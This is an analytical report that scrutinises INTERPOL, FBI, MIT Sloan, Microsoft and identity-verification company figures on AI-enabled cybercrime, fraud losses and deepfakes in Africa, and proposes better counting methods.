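The shares in the last column are calculated from the FBI's counts. They may be too low, because the crime types the FBI lists add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 tagged complaints, and the FBI doesn't explain the rest.

The tag seems to be most common where victims can see or hear the AI, or where the offender advertises it. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the tagged losses, and some of these complaints are probably about frauds like CBEX. Phishing is near the bottom, but victims can't see how someone wrote an email. It is hard to believe that criminals used AI in only 0.4% of phishing cases in 2025, given the free tools available.

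AI-tagged investment losses were USD 632 million, out of total investment losses of more than USD 8 billion. The FBI argues that this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the same gap would appear if the criminals in the other cases hadn't used AI.

News coverage again made the figures sound more certain than they were. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the USD 632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", though the tag requires no confirmation. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article on a security news site, called the USD 893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a minimum only if every tagged complaint involved AI as a tool. However, the phishing figure is so low that the tag probably misses many more cases than it wrongly includes.

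### Profits, forum posts and a withdrawn paper

INTERPOL's work outside Africa doesn't supply the missing share either. Its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) lists a "global surge" in AI-enhanced fraud among its key findings, but gives no share of cases. INTERPOL's announcement of the assessment (2026) said that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". Help Net Security reported this more cautiously, as something investigators believe. Even if AI makes fraud that much more profitable, AI-enhanced fraud could still be rare.

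The FBI's figures allow a rough comparison. The average reported loss was about USD 40,000 for an AI-tagged complaint and USD 20,700 for all complaints. Much of that difference comes from investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI. For investment fraud alone, the averages were about USD 145,000 with the tag and USD 118,500 overall, a difference of 22%. Neither difference is close to a factor of 4.5. However, these figures measure victims' losses, not criminals' profits, and AI could raise profits by cutting costs or finding more victims. The comparison could also be misleading if the most capable gangs adopted AI first, since they would have earned more anyway.

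For Asia and the South Pacific, INTERPOL reported that discussions of deepfakes on criminal forums and Telegram channels rose by 600% between February and June 2024. Forum posts can reveal what criminals are curious about or trying to sell, sometimes before it appears in police cases. But they can't show how many crimes involved a deepfake, because people also post about tools they never buy and advertise tools that don't work. The announcement gives no starting number, so the rise could have been from 10 posts to 70.

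Europol describes specific uses of AI, such as call-centre scripts and voice bots that screen victims before a human takes over, but its sections on AI and online fraud do not give the share of cases that involve AI. Europol calls agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, "a developing driver for crime".

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, gave a much higher figure than any of these. It examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "threat actors utilizing AI". Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

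The paper lists eight AI-using groups and the number of attacks by each, from 815 for LockBit to 74 for Funksec, which add up to exactly 2,272. So the paper seems to label whole groups as AI users and count every attack by them. If a LockBit member used a chatbot once, all 815 LockBit attacks would count. INTERPOL's 55% probably comes from a similar mistake, made with countries instead of criminal groups.

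The evidence for the labels was also weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period they studied. Of the eight, only Funksec has a cited source whose title describes the group as already powered by AI, and that title includes the word "alleged". Counting only Funksec would reduce the share from 81% to 2.6%. Elsewhere the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. These two programs from 2017 spread automatically, but that doesn't require AI.

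MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in late 2025 after security researchers ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that specialists couldn't tell how the authors had determined that AI was involved.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, one of the critics, argued that incident response companies still find attackers getting in by the same methods as before. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his examples, which include stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence against the claim that AI drove most ransomware attacks in those years, but weaker evidence that the attackers didn't use AI, because a stolen password looks the same whether or not a chatbot wrote the email that obtained it.

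### Errors in both directions

Police can miss the use of AI in a crime or wrongly suspect it. INTERPOL writes that most frontline officers and investigators have no training in recognising AI-generated content. Victims often can't help, because they don't know how the offender made a message or a voice. Police may miss the most successful uses of AI most often, because those are the hardest to notice.

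Publicity can cause the opposite error. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks in the MIT Sloan paper and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". INTERPOL ran its African survey the same year, and an officer who had read such articles might well suspect AI behind any fluent email. Some victims may also find it less embarrassing to have fallen for a perfect deepfake than for a crude lie. INTERPOL's own headline could influence the next survey, since many respondents will have read that AI enables more than half of cybercrime in Africa.

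The effect can be large. If 200 of 1,000 cases (20%) involved AI, untrained officers who recognised a quarter of these and wrongly suspected AI in 2% of the other 800 would report 66 cases, or about 7%. Officers who expected AI everywhere might recognise 60% of the real cases but also suspect AI in 40% of the others. They would report 440 cases, or 44%.

INTERPOL doesn't report testing how often AI-enabled crimes are missed or how often other crimes are wrongly labeled AI-enabled. Missed cases are probably the bigger problem for written scams, where AI leaves few visible traces. False alarms seem more likely for poor-quality videos and for anything with "AI trading" in its name.

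### How to do a better count

A better count would start with a written definition and a form for each case. The form would ask separately whether the offender used AI, whether AI helped, whether it was necessary and whether it was the bait. Whoever filled in the form would answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" and have to name the evidence. Fluent wording alone would count as "can't tell". The definition would have to list which tools count as AI, with translation software in its own category.

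A measure of AI-enabled cybercrime would also need to define a case. INTERPOL says one Zambian network defrauded 60,000 people. The network would count as one case if each criminal operation is a case, but as 60,000 if each victim is, and those could outnumber all the other cases in the sample.

Each country would then draw case files at random from its register rather than let officers choose them, because officers are more likely to remember a striking deepfake than a routine invoice fraud. Fifty files from each of the 36 countries would give a sample of 1,800. If this were a simple random sample of all cases, the margin of error would be at most about 2.3 percentage points either way. It would be wider in practice, because countries with more cases would need more weight. For a single country, 50 files would leave a margin of up to 14 points, so the sample could be used to estimate a figure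 for Africa but not to rank countries.

Two trained people, or coders, would read every file without seeing each other's answers. Suppose that on 200 files both say "yes" to AI use 30 times and both say "no" 150 times. They disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying "yes" to 10. They agree on 90% of files, but two people who each say "yes" to a fifth of the files would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, adjusts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Here that is (90 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.69, which researchers often treat as fairly good. A very low value would mean that the definition was too vague to use. A third person could decide the disputed files.

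Two coders can agree and both be wrong, so the count also needs a published error rate. To measure false alarms, the organisers could mix in scam cases from before 2020, with the dates removed. Few of those offenders could have used a modern chatbot or voice cloner, so nearly every "yes" to AI use would be a mistake. To measure missed cases, forensic examiners could search the devices seized in a random subset of cases and compare their findings with the coders' answers.

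A statistician can use both rates to correct the result. Suppose the coders mark 30% of files as AI cases, and the tests show that they catch 70% of real AI cases and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. The corrected share is then (30 − 10) / (70 − 10), or about 33%.

The published result should include the "can't tell" answers so that readers know how much of the uncertainty comes from missing evidence. If 270 of the 1,800 files are a "yes", 630 a "no" and 900 a "can't tell", the AI-enabled share before any correction lies between 15% and 65%. Device searches could narrow that range. At 15 minutes per file, two coders each reading every file would need only about 900 hours in total, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

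## Where the $484 million in losses comes from

The USD 484 million is the total loss figure from a single police operation, Serengeti 2.0, which INTERPOL coordinated between June and August 2025. The USD 192 million that INTERPOL gives for the year before is the total from the first Operation Serengeti, in September and October 2024. Neither figure measures Africa's annual losses from cybercrime.

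In the 2026 report, INTERPOL writes that "reported cybercrime-related losses more than doubled" between 2024 and 2025, and that identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It doesn't mention the two operations alongside these figures. A reader can find the link only by following a footnote back through several other documents.

### Following the footnote

The footnote leads to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which reviews cyberattacks worldwide (Microsoft, 2025). The report's main text doesn't include the loss totals or victim counts, and it doesn't mention Serengeti. It covers Africa only briefly, mostly in discussing groups in Nigeria and South Africa that specialise in business email compromise (BEC). Unless otherwise stated, the report covers July 2024 to June 2025, a period that ended before Serengeti 2.0 finished in August.

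The numbers do appear in Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), a press text that presents the report to business leaders in Africa. According to this text, "the total value of cybercrime surged dramatically" from USD 192 million in 2024 to USD 484 million in 2025. Microsoft published it on 5 November 2025, almost two months before the year ended, so the 2025 figure can't be a full-year total. INTERPOL probably used the press text but cited the report it summarises. INTERPOL calls BEC the "most financially damaging" form of attack, which is the press text's phrase, while the main report calls its impact "disproportionately high".

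INTERPOL's 2026 report cites Microsoft for figures that came from INTERPOL. Microsoft credits the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025), which prints the results of the two operations side by side and gives INTERPOL as the source. *Cybercrime Atlas* describes a project of the same name, in which companies and researchers map criminal networks from public information. Microsoft helped pay for the project's launch, and INTERPOL named the project as a partner in both operations.

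| | Serengeti | Serengeti 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to October 2024 | June to August 2025 |
| Losses | USD 192,976,558 | USD 484,965,199 |
| Victims | 35,224 | 87,858 |
| Average loss per victim | about USD 5,480 | about USD 5,520 |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the totals.

The way the numbers were shortened suggests that those in INTERPOL's 2026 report probably came from Microsoft, not directly from INTERPOL's own announcements. Rounded normally, losses were USD 193 million in the first operation and USD 485 million in the second, which had 88,000 victims. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) gave "nearly USD 193 million" for the first operation. Its *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) gave "nearly 88,000 victims" for the second, but no total for losses. Microsoft cut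 off the remaining digits instead of rounding, which produces USD 192 million, USD 484 million and 87,000 victims. INTERPOL's 2026 report has exactly these three numbers.

The totals started out as a measure of police results. The World Economic Forum printed them next to arrest numbers, under a heading about empowering law enforcement. When INTERPOL announced the second operation, its secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, said that "the results keep growing in scale and impact". Microsoft then left out the operations' names and called the totals the value of cybercrime. Ten months after Urquiza's statement, INTERPOL used the same increase in the totals as evidence that the financial toll of cybercrime had "intensified dramatically".

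The USD 484 million figure seems to have been included in the 2026 report without anyone noticing that it was the total for Serengeti 2.0. A later chapter describes the operation as disrupting networks responsible for USD 300 million in losses, where it would presumably have given the USD 484 million if the connection had been noticed. The same chapter dates the operation to early 2025 and places it in Angola, South Africa and Uganda, although Uganda isn't among the participants that INTERPOL listed in August 2025.

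All four numbers match, so it is very unlikely that INTERPOL took them from separate annual data. A better defence is that INTERPOL wrote of "reported" losses and "identified" victims, and police did identify these victims during the operations. But readers will take "between 2024 and 2025" to mean two calendar years, and the paragraph does not correct that impression.

### What the totals count

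An operation's total is the sum of the losses in the cases police worked on during the operation. It differs from a year's losses in Africa in several ways.

Some of the victims were outside Africa. INTERPOL linked the 2024 cases to financial losses "worldwide", and one case involved a virtual casino in Angola that mainly targeted Brazilian and Nigerian gamblers. The figure that readers take for African losses may therefore include money Brazilians lost there. A Kenyan's losses to a gang in another part of the world would be missing from the total unless police in a participating country took up the case.

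The money could also have been lost long before the operation. Suppose victims of a fraud lose USD 20 million in 2023, USD 20 million in 2024 and USD 10 million in the first half of 2025, when police shut it down. An operation in July 2025 would record a loss of USD 50 million, and anyone who read that total as a figure for 2025 would count five times what the victims lost that year. The figures for 2023 and 2024 would include none of the losses from this fraud. INTERPOL doesn't publish the dates of the losses, so readers can't assign them to the right years.

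Most African countries weren't involved. Nineteen took part in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Algeria, Mozambique and Tunisia took part only in the first operation, and Chad and Seychelles only in the second, so 16 African countries were in both. The second operation was also a few weeks longer. These differences could change the total considerably even if the amount of crime stayed the same.

Better policing also raises the figure. If a country trains more investigators and they take on twice as many cases, the total losses in their cases will probably rise even if criminals steal less. INTERPOL held workshops on cryptocurrency investigations before Serengeti 2.0 and said they contributed directly to its success, so some of the increase could reflect the training.

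It isn't clear what police counted as a loss. INTERPOL gives losses of USD 8.6 million for a card fraud in Kenya. For an investment scam in Nigeria, it gives what the suspect allegedly made, more than USD 300,000, and for a marketing scam in Cameroon, the fees the group collected, at least USD 150,000. The criminal's takings and the victims' losses are about the same in a simple fraud, but the deposits in a Ponzi scheme add up to more than the victims' net loss, and a ransomware victim may lose far more from the interruption than the criminal receives.

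The USD 484 million also doesn't cover all of INTERPOL's own operations. The 2026 report links Operation Sentinel (October and November 2025) to more than USD 21 million in estimated losses and Operation Red Card 2.0 (December 2025 and January 2026) to USD 45 million. If a year's losses were the sum of such operations, the figure for 2025 would be about USD 551 million, assuming no cases overlap.

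Africa's true cybercrime losses in 2025 were very probably larger than USD 484 million. Two-thirds of the continent's countries took no part, many victims never report a crime, and police could only work on a selection of the cases they knew about. The figure is not a strict minimum, though, because some of the money may have been lost on other continents or in earlier years.

### The Zambian investment fraud

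One case accounts for most of the 2025 total. Zambian authorities shut down an online investment fraud that had cost 65,000 people an estimated USD 300 million, according to INTERPOL. The fraudsters ran large advertising campaigns that promised high returns on cryptocurrency, then told victims to download several apps to take part. Police arrested 15 people and were still looking for collaborators overseas when INTERPOL announced the results.

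This case makes up 62% of the operation's losses and 74% of its victims. Without it, the comparison between the two years looks very different:

| | 2024 operation | 2025 operation | 2025 without the Zambian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | USD 193.0 million | USD 485.0 million | USD 185.0 million |
| Victims | 35,224 | 87,858 | 22,858 |

The figures in the last column are calculated by subtraction, and INTERPOL doesn't publish them. They show losses 4% lower than in 2024 and 35% fewer victims. The small fall in losses isn't reliable, since the USD 300 million is a rounded estimate. If the amount police entered for the Zambian case was below about USD 292 million, the other losses rose slightly. The fall in victims is much larger than any plausible rounding error.

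INTERPOL gives 60,000 victims for the same case in its 2026 report, but the figure in the August 2025 announcement it cites is 65,000. A copying mistake seems more likely than a revision. If 60,000 is correct, the remaining cases would have 27,858 victims, still 21% fewer than in 2024.

This comparison is uneven because it removes the largest case from 2025 but leaves 2024 intact. The largest case that INTERPOL described in 2024 was the Kenyan card fraud, worth USD 8.6 million. Without it, the 2024 total is USD 184.4 million, almost the same as the USD 185.0 million left for 2025. The comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 announcement describes cases worth only about USD 15 million of the USD 193 million total, and the rest could include a much larger case.

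The Zambian fraud was real and its victims belong in any count of fraud losses, but the year in which they appear depends on when police closed the case. If Zambian police had finished their work in October 2024, losses would have totaled about USD 493 million in the first operation and about USD 185 million in the second. The same crimes would then have shown a 62% fall in losses and a 77% fall in victims.

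In fraud statistics generally, a few very large schemes account for much of the money, so the total jumps when police uncover one and falls again the next year. Better measures of a trend are the number of cases, the median loss per case, or an average over several years. INTERPOL publishes none of these for the two operations.

Even the USD 300 million estimate may be unreliable. It equals about USD 4,600 per victim, several times Zambia's annual economic output per person. Many of the victims may have lived in other countries, or the fraudsters may have concentrated on people with savings. The estimate could also include fictitious profits shown in the fraudsters' apps. INTERPOL doesn't say where the victims lived or how investigators arrived at the amount. The total of USD 484,965,199 includes this rounded estimate, so it can't be accurate to the dollar.

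### Whether AI-facilitated scams drove the rise

INTERPOL writes in its 2026 report that "AI-facilitated scams, credential harvesting, and automated social engineering campaigns" were the main drivers. Credential harvesting is the theft of login details such as passwords, and social engineering is the manipulation of people into giving up money or access. Grammatically, the explanation applies to the rise in victims from 35,000 to 87,000, but it directly follows the loss figures, so readers will naturally apply it to both.

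The other cases together had fewer victims and slightly lower losses than in 2024, so the whole increase comes from the Zambian fraud. The claim about AI therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI played a large part in it.

INTERPOL has described the Zambian case twice without mentioning AI. The August 2025 announcement attributes the fraud to advertising campaigns and promises of high returns. It also describes an inheritance scam, which it calls one of the oldest internet frauds, and illegal cryptocurrency mining in Angola, and it doesn't mention AI in any of these cases. The 2026 report describes the Zambian network right after Optcoin and AfriQuantumX, which used deepfake videos, but doesn't say that the Zambian fraudsters used them too.

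The announcement of the first operation mentions AI once, in a quote from Jalel Chelba, the head of AFRIPOL, the African Union's body for police cooperation. Chelba says that AFRIPOL's focus now includes "emerging threats like AI-driven malware". None of the cases the announcement describes involves AI.

AI may still have contributed. Press announcements are short, and investigators trying to trace USD 300 million have little reason to find out who wrote the adverts. By 2025, fraudsters could easily have used AI to produce text and pictures for a large campaign, and INTERPOL may have case files showing that they did. But even if fraudsters used AI to write the adverts, it wouldn't be the main cause of 65,000 people losing money, because investment frauds attracted large numbers of victims long before such tools existed.

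The average loss per victim doesn't support the claim either. If AI had made scams more persuasive, each victim might have lost more money, but the average rose by less than 1%. This is weak evidence, since AI could have increased the number of victims without changing how much each one lost, and the mix of cases differed between the two years.

INTERPOL seems to have added the AI explanation itself. The World Economic Forum lists the totals of the two operations without giving a cause for the increase. Microsoft's press text discusses AI at length, but in separate paragraphs, and doesn't connect it to the USD 484 million. A writer who had just read that text could easily have linked the two.

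Zambian police seized domains, phone numbers and bank accounts that may provide evidence to test the claim that AI drove the rise. Neither INTERPOL nor the Zambian authorities have published findings from them yet, so the claim has no published support.

### The USD 5 billion estimate

In the same paragraph as the USD 484 million figure, INTERPOL writes that aggregated estimates suggest "at least USD 5 billion in direct economic damage across Africa in 2025", about ten times as much. INTERPOL mentions underreporting and differences in how countries count, but it doesn't explain how the two figures relate.

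Both figures could be right, because they cover different things. The smaller one covers cases that police in a third of African countries worked on for a few months. The larger one is supposed to cover the whole continent for a year, including unreported crimes. INTERPOL doesn't define "direct economic damage", which may also include losses beyond the money criminals take, such as the cost of repairing systems or business lost while they are offline.

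INTERPOL's footnote for the USD 5 billion cites *Africa Cybersecurity Report – Kenya 2024/2025*, by the Kenyan cybersecurity company Serianu. This is a Kenyan edition, and the years in its title make it unlikely to contain a complete count for 2025. The number may be a projection, or an estimate for an earlier period that INTERPOL applied to 2025. Serianu sells protection against cybercrime, so it also has a commercial interest in high estimates, although that doesn't make this one wrong.

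A rough comparison with the United States suggests the amount is possible. The FBI received reports of USD 20.9 billion in losses in 2025. Africa's combined economy is about a tenth the size of America's, so losses at the same rate would be about USD 2 billion. If African victims report a smaller share of crimes than Americans do, or if the estimate includes more kinds of damage, USD 5 billion wouldn't be surprising. But the comparison can't confirm a figure to within a factor of two or three. It could just as easily justify USD 1 billion, because a smaller share of Africans are online and most have less money in accounts that a criminal could reach.

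INTERPOL puts digital transactions in Africa at more than USD 1.1 trillion in 2025. A loss of USD 5 billion would be less than 0.5% of that, and a loss of USD 484 million would be about 0.04%. Neither share is obviously absurd, so the comparison doesn't help to choose between the two loss figures.

INTERPOL compares the USD 5 billion in losses with USD 15.3 billion in total cybersecurity spending, a figure from the same Serianu report. It calls the difference an "imbalance" that reveals a "critical strategic vulnerability". If the numbers are right, Africa spends three times as much on protection as it loses to cybercrime, which is hard to read as evidence of underspending. Losses might be far higher without the protection, or organisations might be spending the money badly. The two totals don't support either explanation over the other, because they don't measure how many attacks the spending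 prevented.

The 2025 edition of INTERPOL's assessment estimated losses of about USD 3 billion for 2019 to 2025. That is roughly half a billion dollars a year, close to the USD 484 million and only a tenth of the USD 5 billion. If the two editions measure the same thing, they can't both be right, because Africa can't have lost at least USD 5 billion in 2025 alone and USD 3 billion over the whole period. The most likely explanation is a change of source or definition. Concluding from the two estimates that losses have risen sharply would be the same mistake as with the Serengeti totals.

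### Losses in individual countries

National loss figures would be the best check on a continental estimate, but INTERPOL provides very few. It concedes that national data on financial losses "remain inconsistent". For the four countries that would matter most in such a check, because of the size of their digital economies or the attention they get in the report, INTERPOL gives only these amounts:

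| Country | Loss in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | USD 18 million | Storage fees after a ransomware attack held up cargo at major ports |
| Kenya | USD 3.8 million | Money taken from mobile wallets through SIM swaps |
| Ghana | USD 1.3 million | Mobile money fraud, first quarter only |
| South Africa | none given | |

None of these figures is a national total. The Nigerian figure covers one incident and consists of fees that importers had to pay because their goods were stuck, so no criminal received that money. The Ghanaian figure covers only one type of fraud, and would come to about USD 5 million for a full year if the other quarters were similar.

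The Kenyan figure seems to be based on an article about a single phone company, Safaricom, judging by the title in INTERPOL's footnote. INTERPOL writes that criminals obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIMs, so the average loss would be only about USD 31 per card. Most of the cards may never have led to a theft, or most of the victims may have had little in their wallets. SIM swaps are also only part of Kenya's losses. The card fraud that Kenyan police investigated during the first Operation Serengeti cost more than twice as much as a year of SIM swaps.

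A loss of USD 5 billion across Africa's 54 countries would average about USD 93 million each. The amounts in the table are far below that, but they don't refute the estimate because they leave out investment fraud, BEC and most other types of crime. The Zambian case alone was worth more than three times that average.

Official totals from central banks or police would be more useful than these fragments, but they would need adjusting before anyone could add them up. A central bank's figure usually covers what banks and payment companies report to it, so it may leave out victims who willingly sent money to a fraudster. Police totals depend on complaints. If one fraud has victims in three countries, each police force might record the whole loss, and the sum would count it three times. Exchange rates also matter, because when a currency loses half its value against the dollar, the same loss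 in local money looks half as large in dollars.

The gap for South Africa is the most serious. The country has 44% of the vulnerable systems that the Shadowserver Foundation found in Africa, as well as most of the ransomware detections. If these shares even roughly reflect where the damage occurs, a continental total without a reliable South African figure could be badly wrong.

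## Deepfakes, false identities and sextortion

INTERPOL calls deepfakes "the most visible manifestation" of AI in African cybercrime. The best evidence for this comes from companies that run identity checks, which stopped many more deepfakes in 2025 than in 2024, although the numbers started low. Fake videos of famous people promoting investments also appear regularly, but the only loss figure INTERPOL gives for such a video has little support. The largest African figure in INTERPOL's chapter on sextortion mostly counts mass emails that need no AI.

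### How criminals make the forgeries

Voice-cloning programs learn from recordings of many speakers how voices differ. Given a sample of one person's speech, a program computes a set of numbers that represents the voice and can then read any text aloud in that voice. Some programs change a speaker's voice into another during a call. Criminals use cloned voices to pose as a relative or a boss on the phone, or to add speech to a fake video.

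A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body in a video. The program separates the movements of the original face from its appearance, then redraws those movements with the new face. Some programs are fast enough for a live video call, so a fraudster can use one to impersonate an account holder in front of a phone camera.

Scammers can often fake a celebrity endorsement without a face swap, because real footage of the celebrity already exists. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described investment scam videos whose makers generated new audio and altered the speaker's lips to match it. Most of the videos featured Elon Musk.

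Making a synthetic identity takes several steps. A fraudster might combine a real identity number from a data breach with an invented name and address, and use an image generator to make the face or the whole document. INTERPOL says criminals use these identities to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards. Criminals can also use the accounts to move money from other crimes.

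False identities don't require AI, though. The *2026 Digital Identity Fraud in Africa Report* (2026) from Smile ID, which checks customers' identities for African businesses, mentions a 2025 Ugandan case in which an attempt to steal more than USD 100,000 from a bank involved a forged national ID. Smile ID's description of the case doesn't mention AI.

### The steps of a remote identity check

A full remote Know Your Customer (KYC) check has four steps, and a different kind of forgery works against each:

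| Step | What the company checks | Forgery that attacks it | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Whether the photographed ID is genuine | Generated ID, or a real one with a new portrait | Image analysis, comparison with the issuer's records |
| Selfie | Whether the applicant's face matches the ID | Face swap | Face matching, search for the same face in other accounts |
| Liveness test | Whether a living person is in front of the camera | Replayed or face-swapped video | Unpredictable instructions, checks on the phone and camera |
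| Database match | Whether the details belong to a real person | Stolen or partly invented data | Comparison with the photo in a government register |

In the selfie step, software turns the two faces into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. This stops most people who borrow or steal an ID card. But a fraudster who has put their own portrait on a stolen card will match it and pass the liveness test without any deepfake. To catch this, the company has to notice the edited portrait or compare the face with one in an official register.

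Smile ID says fraudsters increasingly change only the portrait on an ID document. Its software looks for lighting that differs between the portrait and the card, and for images that are suspiciously clean, because genuine photos of ID cards usually have some glare or blur.

Liveness tests were first used to stop people from holding a printed photo or a second screen up to the camera. The Biometrics Institute (2026) describes a shift from these "presentation attacks" to injection attacks, in which software feeds a false video into the app in place of the camera's picture. A good fake may look exactly like a real selfie, so the company also needs to check that the video came from a physical camera on a real phone.

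Reusing a face often exposes false identities that look convincing one at a time. In one month of 2025, Smile ID traced more than 160,000 fraudulent attempts to 100 faces. A company that compares each new face with those in its existing accounts can catch the repeats even if every fake passes the other tests. A bank that sees only its own applicants may still miss a face that has appeared at ten other banks.

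Stricter checks also reject more honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them use deepfakes. If a test stops 95 of the deepfakes and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else, it will turn away 1,998 honest applicants, and fewer than 5% of its rejections will be deepfakes. Many Africans also have old phones, poor connections or worn ID cards, and people who bank through text menus on a basic phone can't take a selfie. Smile ID therefore recommends lighter checks for accounts with low limits and stronger ones for large withdrawals and password resets.

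### What the checks catch in each region

The availability of government registers affects which forgeries fraudsters attempt. According to Smile ID, remote face checks are standard in Nigeria and South Africa, while companies in Kenya, Uganda and Zambia rely more on photographed documents. Several French-speaking countries restrict the use of biometric data. The reasons for rejecting suspected fraud in 2025 differed accordingly:

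| Region | Face spoofing | Face doesn't match ID | Document problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| West Africa | 33% | 32% | 13% |
| East Africa | 8% | 33% | 60% |
| Central Africa | 4% | 36% | about 60% |

Repeated faces and failed liveness tests make up most of the remainder in West Africa. Most deepfakes should appear in the face spoofing column, but it also includes ordinary photos and videos. Some of the document problems may also involve AI, because image generators can produce a new portrait.

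Citing the identity-checking company Sumsub, INTERPOL says that Central Africa, where the share of face spoofing is low, saw an increase in synthetic identities "generated using AI to bypass KYC protocols". Smile ID's data, mainly from Cameroon, Gabon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, show mostly borrowed IDs, photocopies, pictures of screens and edited portraits. AI-made identities may still have increased there, but simpler methods seem to be much more common.

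Press coverage has also overstated the figures for Southern Africa. Biometric Update's *87% of failed biometric verifications in Southern Africa due to AI spoofing* gets its headline number by adding the 40% for spoofing to the 47% for faces that didn't match. Someone who presents a stolen ID card with an unaltered selfie would count toward the 47% without having used AI.

### The sevenfold rise in 2024

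The sevenfold rise in deepfakes that INTERPOL cites comes from Smile ID's previous annual report, so it covers only attempts against the company's own clients.

Smile ID (2025) says in the online summary of that report that deepfake incidents "surged sevenfold", but doesn't give the starting number. Neither *Fraud Trends in Africa* (Arku, 2025), an article on the company's website, nor *Surge in deepfakes heightens fraud risk for African businesses* (Onukwue, 2025) gives a count.

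Other figures suggest that deepfakes rose from a low base. Arku reports that biometric fraud fell from 16% of checks in the second quarter to 13% in the fourth, while deepfakes rose sevenfold. Even if deepfakes accounted for all biometric fraud in the fourth quarter, they would have been under 2% of checks in the second, or about 12% of biometric fraud at that time, assuming the number of checks stayed the same. Their real share was presumably much smaller, since people also use printed photos, replayed videos and other people's documents.

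In the 2026 report, Smile ID puts deepfake attempts in Southern Africa at fewer than 200 a month in 2024. If the sevenfold rise also happened there and ended at that level, it started below 30 a month. The total for the whole continent would have been higher, but this suggests hundreds of attempts a month rather than tens of thousands.

With numbers this small, one gang could cause much of a rise. Onukwue quotes Smile ID's chief executive, Mark Straub, on a group that communicated in Chinese on Telegram and stepped up its attacks on African companies in 2024. Its internet addresses suggested it was outside Africa, and it also attacked companies in Germany and Singapore. Its activity declined after Smile ID notified the FBI and African police. Straub added there were "many more out there", but the sevenfold figure doesn't measure how many groups there are.

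Smile ID also said AI-powered selfie anomalies made up 34% of "emerging biometric fraud cases" in 2024. Onukwue reported this as more than a third of "new" cases, which readers could take to mean all cases that year. "Emerging" more likely refers to newer techniques, so AI's share of all biometric fraud may have been much lower than a third.

### Smile ID's figures for 2025

Deepfake attempts in Southern Africa rose from fewer than 200 a month in 2024 to more than 3,000 a month by the end of 2025, according to Smile ID. This is better evidence than the sevenfold figure because it includes a starting number and falls in the year INTERPOL assessed. The increase is also at least fifteenfold, too large for ordinary customer growth to explain.

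The number of criminals could have risen much less than the number of deepfake attempts. In one month of 2025, someone used a single face more than 12,000 times against one platform, four times the monthly total of 3,000 deepfake attempts in Southern Africa. A handful of people with automated tools could therefore have made all 3,000. That total is also small next to the 200 million checks Smile ID ran across Africa in 2025, or nearly 17 million a month.

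Smile ID adds that deepfake attempts "averaged 2%" in 2025, without saying what they were 2% of. The accompanying chart shows all confirmed spoofs, including photos and replayed videos, so the 2% may not be a figure for deepfakes.

Its highest AI figure is 69%, the share of confirmed biometric fraud that involved AI-generated or AI-altered faces. Analysts reviewed thousands of cases to confirm the fraud, but Smile ID rejected 22% of checks for suspected fraud, which would be 44 million if that share applies to all 200 million. The report doesn't say how the analysts chose their cases. If they mainly looked at unusual images or attacks by known gangs, AI would be far more common in their sample than among the other rejected checks.

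Many of the 44 million may not have been fraud either. Arku attributes East Africa's high rejection rate in 2024 largely to poor-quality identity documents in countries such as Zambia, Rwanda and Sudan. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026), from a credit-reporting company that also sells fraud protection, puts suspected digital fraud across Africa at only 2.6% in 2025. The two companies have different clients and count different events, but Smile ID's rate is more than eight times as high, which suggests that it uses "suspected fraud" much more broadly.

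### Sumsub's figures and the sellers' interest

*African economies face uneven fortunes in combating fraud* (Sibanda, 2025) cites Sumsub figures showing that deepfake attempts rose in a year by 367% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 325% in Malawi and 317% in Tanzania. Deepfakes made up 0.71% of fraud attempts, apparently in Tanzania, though the article's wording could also refer to all three countries. In Kenya they made up nearly 10%.

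Multiplying these shares by each country's overall fraud rate gives the proportion of all checks that involved a deepfake. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, gives Sumsub's fraud rate for Tanzania as 5.0%, the highest in Africa. If the 0.71% share applies to Tanzania, about one check in 2,800 there involved a deepfake. IT-Online gives a fraud rate of 2.3% for Kenya, where the proportion works out at about one check in 430.

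Deepfakes can increase while fraud as a whole declines. Sumsub found that deepfake incidents in South Africa rose by 269% while the total fraud rate fell by 31%. If there had been 1,000 fraud attempts the year before, 10 of them deepfakes, there would now be 690 attempts, 37 of them deepfakes, for the same number of checks. The deepfake share would have grown from 1% to more than 5%, partly because other fraud had become rarer. The decline in fraud may not have lasted. IT-Online later reported that Sumsub saw fraud in South Africa more than triple in the second half of 2025, though that figure may cover fewer industries.

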